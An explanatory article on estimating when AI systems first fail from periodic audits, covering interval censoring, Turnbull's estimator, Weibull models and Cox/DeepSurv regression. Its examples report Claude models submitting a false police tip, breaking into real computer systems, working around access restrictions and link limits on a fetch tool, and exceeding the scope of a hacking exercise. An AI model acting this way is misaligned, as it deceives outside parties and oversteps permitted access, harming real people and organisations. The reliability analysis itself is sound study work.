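# Estimating when AI systems first fail from periodic audits: Weibull models, Cox neural networks and interval-censored data

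## What is known when an AI failure is found only at an audit?

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen, such as the death of a patient or the breakdown of a pump. Engineers call it reliability analysis when they apply it to machines. The data are often incomplete because nobody watches every patient or pump all the time. If a doctor tests a patient in March and June and finds an infection only in June, the doctor knows that it began between the two visits but not on which day. Statisticians call such a date interval-censored.

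Audits of AI systems can yield interval-censored data. If a system passes one audit and fails the next, its first failure probably happened between the two. Reliability engineers and medical researchers have long had models for such data. The Weibull distribution describes failure times with two parameters. The Cox model compares the failure rates of units with different features, and several neural networks extend it. All these models depend on correctly stating what an audit has established, which is harder than it looks.

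### Three dates in one incident

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip through a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to a police statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Two days later, the company published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police, who had not known about the tip, then found it in the website's records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached them.

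The failure occurred on 18 July, was detected 72 days later, and was reported to the police nine days after that. An estimate of when systems fail should use only the date of occurrence. A database that listed the incident under 7 October, the date of the report, would overstate the time to failure by 81 days.

The exact date of this failure is known because a time stamp survived. Without it, if Anthropic's last clean check had been on 1 July, the company would have known only that the failure happened in the 89 days up to 28 September.

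### Survival, hazard and covariates

Let the failure time T be the time from a system's deployment to the first occurrence of a defined failure. Three functions describe how T varies across systems.

- The survival function S(t) is the probability that a system has not failed by time t, or P(T > t).
- The hazard h(t) is the rate of failure at time t among systems that have not yet failed. Formally, it is the probability of failing in a very short stretch after t, given no failure before, divided by the length of that stretch.
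- The cumulative hazard H(t) is the hazard added up from deployment to time t. It equals −ln S(t).

Suppose 100 agents (AI systems that act through software tools) are deployed on the same day. Twenty fail in the first month and another twenty in the second, so S(1) = 0.80 and S(2) = 0.60. The risk rose from 20% in the first month to 25% in the second, because only 80 agents had not yet failed when the second month began. The cumulative hazard is −ln 0.80 = 0.22 after one month and −ln 0.60 = 0.51 after two, so the second month added 0.29.

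The logarithm is convenient because it lets us add hazards from one month to the next instead of multiplying chances of survival (0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60). The cumulative hazard can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. For example, it is 2.3 when only ten of the hundred agents remain clean.

Covariates are recorded features of a system that may help predict its failure time, such as the model version, the tools or the type of task. Suppose half of the hundred agents could browse the web, and 30 of those 50 failed within two months, compared with 10 of the other 50. S(2) is then 0.40 with browsing and 0.80 without, so the overall figure of 0.60 doesn't describe either group.

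### Types of censoring

A failure time is censored when an observer knows it only in part. In every row of the table except the last, auditors inspect the system 30, 60 and 90 days after deployment. A round bracket excludes the endpoint and a square one includes it, so (30, 60] means after day 30 and no later than day 60.

| Type of observation | What the auditors have | What they know about T, in days |
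|---|---|---|
| Exact | A complete log with the first forbidden tool call on day 41 | T = 41 |
| Interval-censored | A clean audit on day 30 and a failed one on day 60 | (30, 60] |
| Left-censored | A failure already present at the first audit | (0, 30] |
| Right-censored | Clean audits up to and including day 90 | (90, ∞) |
| Current status | A single audit, on day 45 | (0, 45] if failed, (45, ∞) if clean |

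Left-censored times are also intervals, with L = 0, as are right-censored times, with R = ∞. The probability that a failure falls in (L, R] is S(L) − S(R). The estimation methods in the next section start from this probability.

Current status data arise when, for example, a regulator inspects each of 500 customer-service chatbots once. Each result gives little information on its own, but together the results can trace the curve if the regulator inspects the chatbots at different ages and those ages are unrelated to when the chatbots fail. If 10% of the chatbots inspected at one month have failed, and 25% of those inspected at three months, then S is about 0.90 at one month and 0.75 at three. Inspecting all 500 at the same age would give only one point on the curve.

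Two other situations are easily confused with left-censoring. In the first, an auditor takes over an agent that has been running for an unknown length of time, watches it continuously and sees it fail 40 days later. If old records show no earlier failure, the agent lasted at least 40 days, so its time to failure is right-censored, even though the unknown part comes before the auditor arrived. The second is truncation, in which some units never enter the data. If a company studies only the agents in service on 1 October, it misses any agent that failed in August and was taken out of service. The remaining agents then make the whole population look more reliable than it was.

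### What must be settled before any estimate

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. The operating envelope is the set of conditions the claim covers, including the intended users, the kinds of input and the tools. Evidence is valid only while those conditions stay materially the same. Anyone estimating T has to make a practical choice about each requirement.

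One choice is what to treat as the unit that fails. Pan and colleagues treat a deployed AI system as more than its model: it includes data, software, tools, memory and human oversight. On that view, "Claude Haiku 4.5" has no single failure time, because the same model works in many settings with different tools and instructions. The unit in the Philadelphia case is the model together with its browsing tools and the instructions for that job. The choice of unit also affects what counts as a failure. In four incidents that Anthropic described in September 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. If the test environment is part of the system, the system had already failed when it was misconfigured, before the model did anything.

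The clock also needs a starting point, and deployment is the natural one, but AI systems change while in use. Pan and colleagues recommend that engineers document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest the affected parts, since evidence from the old configuration may no longer apply. An analyst can treat an updated system as a new unit, resetting the clock to zero and right-censoring the old unit on the day of the update, or can keep the clock running and include the version as a covariate that changes over time. Resetting the clock makes sense when an update replaces most of what could fail. If risk builds up in something that survives the update, such as the agent's stored memory, resetting understates the new unit's age. Censoring the old unit at the update is also a problem if the operator made the update because the system was already showing signs of trouble.

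Time to failure can also be measured on different scales. Calendar days are easy to record, but they count idle and busy days equally. Pan and colleagues list miles, task-hours and tool calls as possible measures of exposure, meaning the amount of use during which a failure could have happened. If two agents both fail on day 30, one after 6,000 tool calls and the other after 300, their failure times are the same in days but differ by a factor of twenty in tool calls.

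Records of self-driving cars show how much it matters to account for distance driven. Pan and colleagues analysed disengagements, meaning exits from autonomous mode, on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Zoox had 0.593 disengagements per thousand miles, about seven times Waymo's rate of 0.083, although Waymo had more in total (224, compared with 58 for Zoox).

The right time scale depends on the failure. Tool calls suit a fault that can occur at each action, while calendar time may be better for one caused by changes outside the system, such as documents going out of date. An operator who records the agent's tool-call count at every audit can later convert an interval of (30, 60] days to tool calls without keeping a full log.

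The hardest choice is how to define failure, as the false tip shows. Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted by ABC News. It is debatable whether the model failed on 18 July if failure means breaking an explicit instruction, but if failure means sending false information to an outside party, it failed at 11:27 that evening.

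Anthropic's own report grouped its cases into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits in a tool for fetching web pages

An auditor who counts all four will record a first failure no later than one who counts only the sensitive forms, because a wider definition of failure never makes T later. Two estimates of time to failure are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition. Pan and colleagues would define failure more broadly than most people expect, counting a correct answer as a failure of reasoning if it rests on invalid reasoning. They would count it as a success when a system stops and refers a doubtful case to a human.

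T also covers only the first failure. A language model that sends one false tip keeps running and may send another. Pan and colleagues treat repeated failures as a recurrent process, where N(t) is the number of failures up to time t. The methods for T use less of the record, but they estimate when the failures began, which is the question an audit most often raises.

### When the interval is real and when it is not

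The first failure can be placed between two audits only if it leaves evidence that the later audit can find. This is often true in medicine, where an infection that starts in April is still there in June. It is also true of some AI failures. For example, attackers can plant false entries in an agent's memory that steer its later actions. If the memory doesn't record dates, an auditor who finds such an entry on day 60, after a clean inspection on day 30, has an interval-censored failure time. But a single unauthorised action may be over in a second, and an audit that only tests how the agent behaves on day 60 will not detect what it did on day 41. An imperfect audit can also miss a lasting fault, and there are separate methods for handling that problem.

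If an operator stores every action with a time stamp and can search the whole record, it can trace a failure found on day 60 to the minute it happened, not just to an interval. Pan and colleagues say such a log must link the system's task, configuration and exposure with its tool use, memory changes, permission checks, human interventions and external effects, in enough detail to reconstruct the event. They know of no long-term field record of this kind for AI agents. Incident registries exist, but they lack exposure data, so nobody can compute a failure rate from them. The same data are missing in the Philadelphia case, where the time of the failure is known to the minute, but estimating a hazard would also require the number of similar tasks the system completed without incident.

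A log also has to be searched in full. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts (stored records of what a model did) and found three cases of unauthorised access. The scan missed a set of transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found that set and in it a fourth case, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude's review found the same four cases and no others as severe. Anyone who compiled failure times at the end of July would have wrongly recorded the system in the January case as not yet having failed (right-censored), although its failure was already logged with a date.

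Many operators will not be able to store everything. Suppose an operator keeps a random tenth of an agent's sessions and finds a failure in one from day 50. This shows only that T is no later than day 50, since earlier failures may have been in the discarded sessions. If there had been five earlier failures, in separate sessions, the chance that the sample missed all of them is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. The observation looks exact but is left-censored at day 50. Even if the sampled sessions through day 50 contain no failures, T could still be day 50 or earlier. Failures can also be hard to date when their effects occur outside the operator's own systems. If an agent's message sets off a harmful process on someone else's server, the operator's log may hold the message but no sign of the harm, and dating the failure then depends on whether the other party kept records.

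Behaviour that appears only under special test conditions may have no failure date. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That proportion cannot be used to estimate when a deployed copy with its safeguards on would first do something similar, and the tendency may have been there since the model's release.

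Treating such tests as audits can even produce a failure time by chance. Suppose an auditor runs the exercise on day 30 and again on day 60, and the model has a 21% chance of overstepping each time. The probability of a pass followed by a fail is 0.79 × 0.21, or about one in six. In that case, the auditor would record a failure in the interval (30, 60], although the system had not changed.

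## How are failure times estimated from audit intervals, and what does a Weibull model add?

Once auditors have intervals that contain the first failures, they can estimate the survival function without guessing the exact failure dates. Suppose a company deploys 100 systems on the same day and audits each one at months 3, 6, 9 and 12. Every failure leaves lasting evidence, and every audit finds it. The auditors find 18 failed systems at month 3, 12 more at month 6, 9 more at month 9 and 7 more at month 12. The other 54 show no failure through month 12.

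### The interval likelihood

The likelihood of a survival curve is the probability of the recorded data if that curve were correct. Statisticians usually choose the curve with the highest likelihood, called the maximum likelihood estimate.

Each system contributes the probability of its recorded interval, S(L) − S(R). This is just S(L) for a system still clean at its last audit, and 1 − S(R) for one that had already failed at its first. When systems fail independently of each other, these probabilities multiply. The likelihood for the 100 systems is therefore

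(1 − S(3))^18 × (S(3) − S(6))^12 × (S(6) − S(9))^9 × (S(9) − S(12))^7 × S(12)^54

The audit schedule does not appear in this product, for a reason Huang and Wellner give in *Interval Censored Survival Data*. If the schedule is unrelated to when systems fail, the probability of each record is the probability of its audit dates times the probability of failing between them. The first factor is the same for every candidate curve, so it doesn't affect which curve fits best. Du and Sun (2021), in *Statistical Analysis of Interval-Censored Failure Time Data*, use the slightly weaker condition that audit times are independent of the failure time among systems with the same covariates. This condition is called independent censoring, and ordering an audit because a system is behaving oddly can violate it.

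### An estimate without a formula for the curve

A nonparametric estimate assumes only that S(t) never rises. It is easy to compute for the 100 systems because they share the same audit dates and their intervals do not overlap. The likelihood is highest when the probability of failing in each interval equals the share of systems that failed in it. Those shares are 0.18, 0.12, 0.09 and 0.07, so S is 0.82 at month 3, 0.70 at month 6, 0.61 at month 9 and 0.54 at month 12. The month 12 estimate has a standard error of √(0.54 × 0.46 / 100), or about 0.05, so its 95% confidence interval is about 0.44 to 0.64.

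In practice, some systems miss an audit, others start late, and the intervals overlap. In 1973, the statistician Richard Peto used a general-purpose numerical search to find the maximum likelihood curve for such data. Turnbull (1976), in *The Empirical Distribution Function with Arbitrarily Grouped, Censored, and Truncated Data*, replaced the search with a simpler procedure that also covers truncated data.

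Turnbull first worked out where the curve can fall. If one lists all the left and right ends of the recorded intervals in order, the estimate needs to place probability only in the stretches that begin at a left end and finish at the next right end, with no other endpoint between them. Moving probability into these stretches from elsewhere never lowers the likelihood. The procedure then goes as follows:

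1. Give each stretch a positive starting probability, for example the same one.
2. Divide each system among the stretches in which it could have failed, in proportion to their current probabilities.
3. Add up the shares in each stretch and divide by the number of systems. The results are the new probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing.

Suppose four of the twelve failures found at month 6 were in systems that had missed their month 3 audit. The intervals for these four systems are now (0, 6] instead of (3, 6]. With equal starting probabilities, the first round assigns two of the four to each quarter, which gives 0.20 for the first quarter and 0.10 for the second. The next round splits the four two to one, because the first quarter now has twice the probability of the second, and gives 0.207 and 0.093. The estimates settle at 0.208 and 0.092, a ratio of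 18 to 8, which is the same as among the systems whose quarter of failure is known. S(3) falls from 0.82 to 0.79, and S(6) stays at 0.70.

Turnbull called an estimate self-consistent if another round of the procedure would leave it unchanged. The maximum likelihood estimate is always self-consistent, but other estimates can be too. *Maximum Likelihood for Interval Censored Data* (Gentleman and Geyer, 1993) gives an example with six units, whose intervals are (0, 1], (0, 2], (0, 2], (1, 3], (1, 3] and (2, 3]. Probabilities of 1/2, 0 and 1/2 for the three unit-long stretches are self-consistent, but the maximum likelihood estimate is 1/3 for each stretch, with a likelihood 40% higher. The procedure cannot move from the first estimate to the second because it never turns a zero into a positive number. An analyst who sets very small probabilities to zero to save time can therefore end up with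 the wrong estimate.

Gentleman and Geyer recommend a check that needs little computation. For each stretch, the check takes every unit that could have failed in it and adds up one divided by the estimated probability of that unit's whole interval. If the estimate maximizes the likelihood, the total equals the number of units for any stretch with positive probability, and is no larger than that for any stretch with zero probability. In the wrong answer above, four units could have failed in the middle stretch, and each of their intervals has probability 1/2, so the total is 8. There are only 6 units, so the middle stretch should have some probability.

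Turnbull's procedure can also converge slowly, and newer software often switches to another method partway. The program used in *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data* (2026) starts with Turnbull's procedure and finishes with Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the likelihood to take larger steps.

Audit data cannot show when within an interval the failures occurred. The likelihood depends only on the survival curve's values at the audits, so any two curves that pass through 0.82 at month 3 and 0.70 at month 6 fit the second quarter equally well. All twelve systems that failed in that quarter might have failed on the day after the first audit or on the day before the second. Turnbull therefore left his estimate undefined inside such intervals. Software draws a step or a sloping line there by convention, but the data show only that S(4.5) is between 0.70 and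 0.82.

The end of the curve can also be misleading. Gentleman and Geyer also analysed data on 46 women who had radiotherapy for early breast cancer, where the date of cosmetic deterioration was known only to lie between clinic visits. The estimate places 47% of the probability between months 46 and 48. No one had a visit without deterioration after month 46, and one patient's interval ended at month 48, so the procedure puts all the remaining probability into those two months. An audit programme could produce the same misleading drop if one system failed at an unusually late audit.

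### Fitting a Weibull curve

A Weibull model replaces the free-form curve with a formula, S(t) = exp(−(t/η)^k). The scale η is the time by which 63% of systems have failed, whatever the shape k. Substituting the formula into the interval likelihood, a system with the interval (L, R] contributes

exp(−(L/η)^k) − exp(−(R/η)^k)

and a system that stayed clean contributes exp(−(L/η)^k). Only two numbers remain to be found, and common statistical software can search for them. In JMP's *Example of an Interval-Censored Accelerated Failure Time Model* (2026), the user supplies one column of lower bounds and one of upper bounds, and leaves the upper bound empty for a right-censored unit.

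An older method needs only a ruler. The cumulative hazard of a Weibull is H(t) = (t/η)^k, so

ln H(t) = k ln t − k ln η

A plot of ln H against ln t should therefore be a straight line with slope k. For the 100 systems, −ln S gives cumulative hazards of 0.198, 0.357, 0.494 and 0.616 at the four audits. The least-squares line through these four points has a slope of 0.82 and gives an η of 21.4 months. The median, the time by which half the systems have failed, is η(ln 2)^(1/k), or 13.7 months.

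Engineers have long used this kind of plot for inspection data. In an example from SAS, a maker of statistical software, inspectors looked for cracks in 167 turbine parts on eight occasions and found them in 94 parts. A line through the eight points has a slope, k, of about 1.5, so the hazard of cracking rose with age. The hazard in the AI example falls with age because k is below 1.

Fitting the line by ruler treats all four points as equally reliable and independent, but each point includes the failures counted in the ones before it. Maximum likelihood weights the counts correctly. It gives a k of 0.81, an η of 21.8 months and a median of 13.8 months, so the ruler's estimates are close in this case. Maximum likelihood also provides standard errors, from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. The sharper the peak, the smaller the standard errors, because nearby parameter values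 fit much worse.

The standard error of k is 0.14, and its approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.53 to 1.09. Because this interval includes k = 1, the data are compatible with a constant hazard. The interval for η, calculated on a logarithmic scale, is 14 to 34 months, and the interval for the median is 9.5 to 20 months. The table compares the two models with the record.

| Result | Auditors' count | Weibull fit | Constant-hazard fit |
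|---|---|---|---|
| Failed by month 3 | 18 | 18.2 | 14.7 |
| Failed in months 3–6 | 12 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| Failed in months 6–9 | 9 | 9.0 | 10.7 |
| Failed in months 9–12 | 7 | 7.4 | 9.1 |
| Still clean at month 12 | 54 | 53.9 | 53.0 |

The Weibull counts are closer, as they must be with an extra parameter. A likelihood-ratio test of whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce gives a p-value of 0.22, so a hundred systems over a year are not enough to establish that the hazard fell.

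The Weibull model estimates survival between audits and after the last one. It puts S(4.5) at 0.76, where the nonparametric estimate gave only a range. It also places about 8 of the first 18 failures in the first month, although the first audit was at month 3. These estimates come from the Weibull formula, and the audits cannot confirm them.

The median needs even more caution because it lies beyond the last audit. At month 12, 54% of the systems were still clean, so the nonparametric estimate has no median. The median's confidence interval of 9.5 to 20 months accounts for uncertainty in k and η, but not for the possibility that failure times don't follow a Weibull distribution.

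One alternative is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the failure time follows a bell curve. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Weibull distribution*, a well-chosen log-normal stays within 0.038 of a Weibull at every age. With 100 systems, the standard error of S near the median is larger than that, so one can hardly distinguish the two from the data. A straight line through the same four audits on log-normal axes gives a curve within half a percentage point of every observed value and a median of 14.4 months, close to the Weibull's 13.7. At five years, however, the Weibull line implies that 10% of systems are still clean, and the log-normal line implies 20%. The five-year figure therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of formula, whereas the median is only a modest extrapolation, two months past the last audit.

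### Two arguments for the Weibull form

The first argument is that the Weibull hazard is flexible. Its formula is

h(t) = (k/η)(t/η)^(k−1)

which can fall, stay level or rise depending on k. The usual simpler choice, the exponential distribution, allows only a constant hazard. A background paper in the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) calls that assumption "very special and highly restrictive" and discourages its use without good support. The Weibull removes the restriction at the cost of one more parameter.

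But a Weibull hazard can only rise, only fall or stay constant over the whole life of the system. It cannot fall while operators fix early faults and then rise as stored memory fills with errors, and it cannot jump when a new model version arrives. Fitting one Weibull model to deployed AI systems therefore assumes that no such changes happened during the study, or that the analyst handled them by adding covariates or restarting time at zero after each change.

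The formula also implies that every system eventually fails, because S(t) goes to zero. But some systems may be unable to fail in the defined way. For example, if the failure is submitting a form on a real website, an agent without web access can't fail. Du and Sun describe cure models, a term from medical statistics for models that estimate both the share of units that will never fail and the failure times of the rest. In the example with 54 clean systems, a year of audits would look much the same whether all of them would fail later or some were immune.

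The second argument concerns the smallest of many failure times. A chain breaks when its weakest link breaks. Weibull (1951), in *A Statistical Distribution Function of Wide Applicability*, used this picture to introduce his distribution: if each of n links holds with probability 1 − P, the chain holds with probability (1 − P)^n. For failure times, suppose a system has n independent sources of failure and that each has caused a failure by an early time t with probability close to ct^k, where c is a small constant. The system is still clean at time t with probability

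(1 − ct^k)^n ≈ exp(−nct^k)

This is a Weibull survival function with η = (nc)^(−1/k). Adding more sources of failure reduces η but doesn't change k, which depends only on how the risk from each source grows at the start. Abernethy (2023), in *The New Weibull Handbook*, credits E.J. Gumbel with showing that the Weibull is one of the limiting distributions for smallest values.

The weakest-link argument for a Weibull seems to suit T, because a first failure is the earliest of all the failures a system could have, but the argument's conditions may not hold. Minitab's *Weibull distribution in reliability analysis* describes the weakest-link model as one of "many identical and independent processes leading to failure". An agent with hundreds of tools and data feeds, each able to cause trouble by itself, might come close to meeting these conditions. Anthropic reported only four categories of unintended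 action, and they are far from identical. They may not be independent either, because one tendency in the underlying model, such as working around obstacles, can produce several kinds of failure at once. If a single source causes most of the failures, the distribution of T is close to that source's distribution, which need not be a Weibull. If each source follows a Weibull but with a different value of k, the cumulative hazard is a sum of different powers of t, and a plot of ln H against ln t is curved.

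Weibull's own case for the formula was more modest than the second argument. He chose a power of t because it was the simplest function that met the general requirements, and he thought it "utterly hopeless" to expect a theoretical basis for the distribution of things like the strength of materials. He advised picking a simple function, testing it, and keeping it until a better one turned up. He tried his own on steel, cotton fibres, fly ash and the heights of British men, and wrote that he had never believed it was always valid. The same approach suits AI audits, where neither argument is strong enough to replace a check against the data.

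### How much information the intervals lose

Interval-censored data give less precise estimates than exact failure dates because they record only which two audits each failure fell between. If the hazard is a constant λ and audits take place at intervals of τ until every system has failed, the loss of precision has a simple formula that depends only on x = λτ. The average time to failure is 1/λ, so x is the gap between audits as a fraction of that average.

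The comparison uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine a parameter. In large samples, the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate is one divided by the total information. For one observation, the information is the variance of the derivative of its log-likelihood.

With an exact failure time T, the log-likelihood is ln λ − λT and its derivative with respect to λ is 1/λ − T. The information about λ is the variance of this derivative, which equals the variance of T, 1/λ². In terms of x, the information is 1/x².

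With audits, the record consists only of J, the number of clean audits before the failed one. A clean system stays clean through the next gap with probability e^(−x), so

P(J = j) = e^(−jx) (1 − e^(−x))

The logarithm is −jx + ln(1 − e^(−x)), and its derivative with respect to x is −j + 1/(e^x − 1). The second term is fixed, so the information is simply the variance of J:

e^(−x) / (1 − e^(−x))² = 1 / (4 sinh²(x/2))

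Here sinh(y) means (e^y − e^(−y))/2. Dividing by 1/x² gives the efficiency, which is the share of the information that survives:

(x/2)² / sinh²(x/2)

Auditing once per average lifetime (x = 1) has an efficiency of 0.92, so it loses only 8% of the information. The efficiency falls to 0.72 at x = 2 and 0.30 at x = 4. For small x the loss is about x²/12, so halving an already short gap between audits adds very little information.

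Few audit programmes run until every system has failed. *Optimal designs for inspection times of interval-censored data* (Malevich and Müller, 2018) derives the information for a fixed number I of equally spaced inspections. The formula is the one above multiplied by 1 − e^(−Ix), the probability that a system fails before the last inspection. This factor accounts for the information lost by stopping early, and it would also apply if exact failure dates were recorded over the same period. Malevich and Müller calculate that five equally spaced inspections can keep 93% of the information in complete exact data, and a single inspection 65%, but only at the best inspection times, which depend on the unknown λ.

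In the example, the constant-hazard fit gives λ = 0.053 per month, so x is 0.16 for quarterly audits. The gaps between audits lose only 0.2% of the information about λ. Stopping at month 12, when more than half of the systems had not yet failed an audit, loses 53%. To estimate a constant failure rate, the company would therefore learn far more by continuing the audits for another year than by auditing monthly.

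That conclusion depends on the hazard being constant. Under the fitted Weibull, exact dates over the same twelve months would have reduced the standard error of k from 0.14 to 0.11, so the quarterly intervals keep only about 60% of the information about the shape. Much of the evidence for a changing hazard comes from the timing of early failures, and the first audit at month 3 puts these into a single interval. A single audit of all 100 systems at month 12 would keep 97% of the information that exact dates over the year hold about a constant λ, but it could not be used to estimate k, because a Weibull curve of any shape can pass through one point.

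### When each system has only one audit

The nonparametric estimate is easy to compute from current status data on systems of different ages. The analyst sorts the systems by age at audit and calculates the share that have failed at each age. Wherever an older group has a lower share than a younger one, the analyst merges the two and uses their average. If 10% of systems had failed at one month, 8% at two months and 25% at three, with equal numbers in each group, the estimate would be 9% for the first two ages and 25% for the third.

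This estimate improves unusually slowly as the number of systems, n, grows. Most statistical errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so halving them takes four times the data. Huang and Wellner cite a 1987 theorem by Piet Groeneboom showing that this estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times the data. The theorem applies when the audit ages vary continuously and are independent of the failure times.

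The cube-root rate follows from a rough calculation. Let F(t) = 1 − S(t) be the share of systems that have failed by age t, f its slope and g the density of audit ages. A single audit shows only whether a system has already failed, so estimating F(t) requires averaging over systems audited at ages near t. A window of width w contains about ngw of the n systems, and the random error of their average is about √(F(1 − F)/(ngw)). Within the window, F itself changes by about fw. Widening the window reduces the first error and increases the second. The two balance when w is proportional to 1/n^(1/3), and both errors then shrink at that rate.

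A Weibull fit avoids the problem because it uses audits at all ages to estimate the same two parameters, so its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Suppose the true curve is the Weibull fitted above and auditors check each system once, at a random age between 0 and 12 months. With 1,000 systems, the large-sample formulas give a standard error for F(6) of about 3.6 percentage points without a model and 1.5 with the Weibull. With 8,000 systems, the standard errors are 1.8 and 0.5. The Weibull's advantage grows with the amount of data, but so does the risk of false confidence, because if the true curve is not a Weibull, the estimate converges to a wrong value while its standard error shrinks.

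Repeated audits at irregular ages do not restore the usual convergence rate. For two random audits per system, *Fast approximations of pseudo-observations in the context of right-censoring and interval-censoring* (2021) gives a rate of 1/n^(1/3) or 1/(n log n)^(1/3) for the nonparametric estimate. The second rate, which is slightly faster, requires some pairs of audits to fall very close together, because those pairs locate the failure time almost exactly.

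Huang and Wellner point out that when all audits instead fall on a few set ages, S can be estimated at those ages by counting, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This is why the standard error of S(12) in the example was easy to calculate. But S stays unknown between the set ages, however many systems the company audits.

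## Why can DeepSurv not be trained directly on audit results?

The Weibull curve and Turnbull's estimate describe a whole group of systems. An operator may also want to know whether some systems fail sooner than others, such as agents with web access compared with agents without it. Medical researchers usually answer such questions with the Cox model, which the statistician David Cox published in 1972. DeepSurv extends that model with a neural network. Both models learn from the order in which systems fail, which audits often don't reveal.

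### The Cox model and its partial likelihood

The Cox model splits the hazard of a system with covariates x into two factors:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the same for all systems and can have any shape. The relative risk, r = exp(βx), depends only on the covariates. If x is 1 for agents with web access and 0 for the rest, a β of 0.69 means web access doubles the hazard, because e^0.69 is about 2. Under the proportional hazards assumption, the hazard doubles at every age. With several covariates, βx becomes a weighted sum of them.

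Cox found a way to estimate β without knowing the baseline hazard. Suppose system A has web access and a relative risk of 2, while B and C have no web access and a relative risk of 1. A fails in month 2, B fails in month 4, and C is still clean at month 12, when the study ends. The calculation takes the failures in order:

1. When A failed, all three systems were at risk, with hazards of 2h₀, h₀ and h₀. Given that one of them failed at that moment, the probability that it was A is 2h₀/4h₀, or 1/2.
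2. When B failed, only B and C were still at risk, so the probability that it was B is also 1/2.
3. C did not fail, so it adds no factor of its own, but it counts in both denominators.

The product, 1/4, is the partial likelihood. In general,

L(β) = ∏ rᵢ / (sum of rⱼ over all systems j still at risk when i failed)

where the product runs over the failures i. The estimate of β is the value that makes L largest. The baseline hazard cancels out of every factor, and the dates matter only through the order they imply. If B had failed in month 11 instead of month 4, the result would still be 1/4.

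### DeepSurv

A weighted sum misses some patterns unless the analyst adds them by hand. Web access might be risky only for agents that also have stored memory, for instance. Katzman, Shaham and colleagues (2018), in *DeepSurv*, a paper they first posted in 2016, replaced βx with g(x), the output of a neural network that can learn such combinations from data. They kept Cox's criterion. The network's training minimizes

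−(1/N) ∑ [g(xᵢ) − ln ∑ exp(g(xⱼ))]

plus a penalty on large weights. The outer sum runs over the N failures, and the inner one over the systems still at risk at each failure. Apart from the penalty, this is minus the logarithm of the partial likelihood, averaged over the failures.

David Faraggi and Richard Simon built a small network of this kind in 1995, but it did not outperform the linear Cox model. DeepSurv outperformed the linear model on all four real medical datasets that Katzman and colleagues tried. They measured this with the C-index, which is roughly the share of patient pairs for which a model correctly predicts who dies first. Guessing scores 0.5. On heart attack patients, DeepSurv scored 0.87 and the linear model 0.82, while the gains on the other three datasets were between 0.02 and 0.04. A random survival forest, which combines many decision trees, scored higher than both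 on the heart attack data, at 0.89. All these data were exact or right-censored, so every patient had a single recorded time, either of the event or of the last contact.

### Overlapping intervals

DeepSurv takes one time per unit and a marker for whether the unit failed at that time or was last seen clean then. A failure found at an audit is recorded as two times, L and R. Suppose that A failed in (0, 3], B failed in (2, 5], and C was clean at month 12. If A failed first, the partial likelihood is 1/4, as before. If B failed first, it is 1/4 for B times 2/3 for A, which is 1/6. The audits do not show which system failed first, because both may have failed between months 2 and 3.

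To average the two values, weighting each by the probability of its order, the analyst needs the baseline hazard, which the partial likelihood was designed to avoid. For example, if h₀ is a constant 0.05 per month, the chance that B failed first, given the two intervals, is about 5%. If almost all of the hazard falls between months 2 and 3, perhaps because of a faulty update, the chance is close to one half. *Proportional Hazards Regression for Interval‐Censored Outcomes With an Interval‐Censored Covariate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that, with interval-censored outcomes, one cannot easily estimate the coefficients separately from the baseline hazard.

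They also describe older methods that avoid estimating the baseline hazard by considering every order of failures the intervals allow. The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of failures in an interval. In the earlier example of 100 systems, the 18 failures found at month 3 could have happened in 18!, or about 6.4 quadrillion, different orders, so these methods have to sample orders or use another shortcut.

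### Ties from common audit dates

When all audits fall on the same dates, as in that example, the analyst knows which failures came in earlier quarters but not the order of failures within a quarter. If they enter the audit date as the failure time, 18 failures are tied at month 3, 12 at month 6, and so on.

Yang, Abraham and colleagues (2022) point out in *FastCPH* that DeepSurv's original code assumes no two failures are tied. It computes the sums over systems at risk as running totals down a sorted list, so if A and B are tied, it gives 1/4 or 1/6 depending on which is listed first.

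Statisticians have two standard approximations for ties. Breslow's uses the full set of systems at risk for every failure in the tie. Efron's reduces the denominator step by step, as if an average member of the tied group left after each failure. The table applies both approximations to systems A and B, which are tied at month 3, with no failure yet found in C. Estimation depends on how much the likelihood rises when A's relative risk goes from 1 to 2.

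| Treatment of the tie | Likelihood if A's risk is 1 | Likelihood if A's risk is 2 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over both orders | 0.167 | 0.208 | 25% |
| Efron | 0.167 | 0.200 | 20% |
| Breslow | 0.111 | 0.125 | 12.5% |

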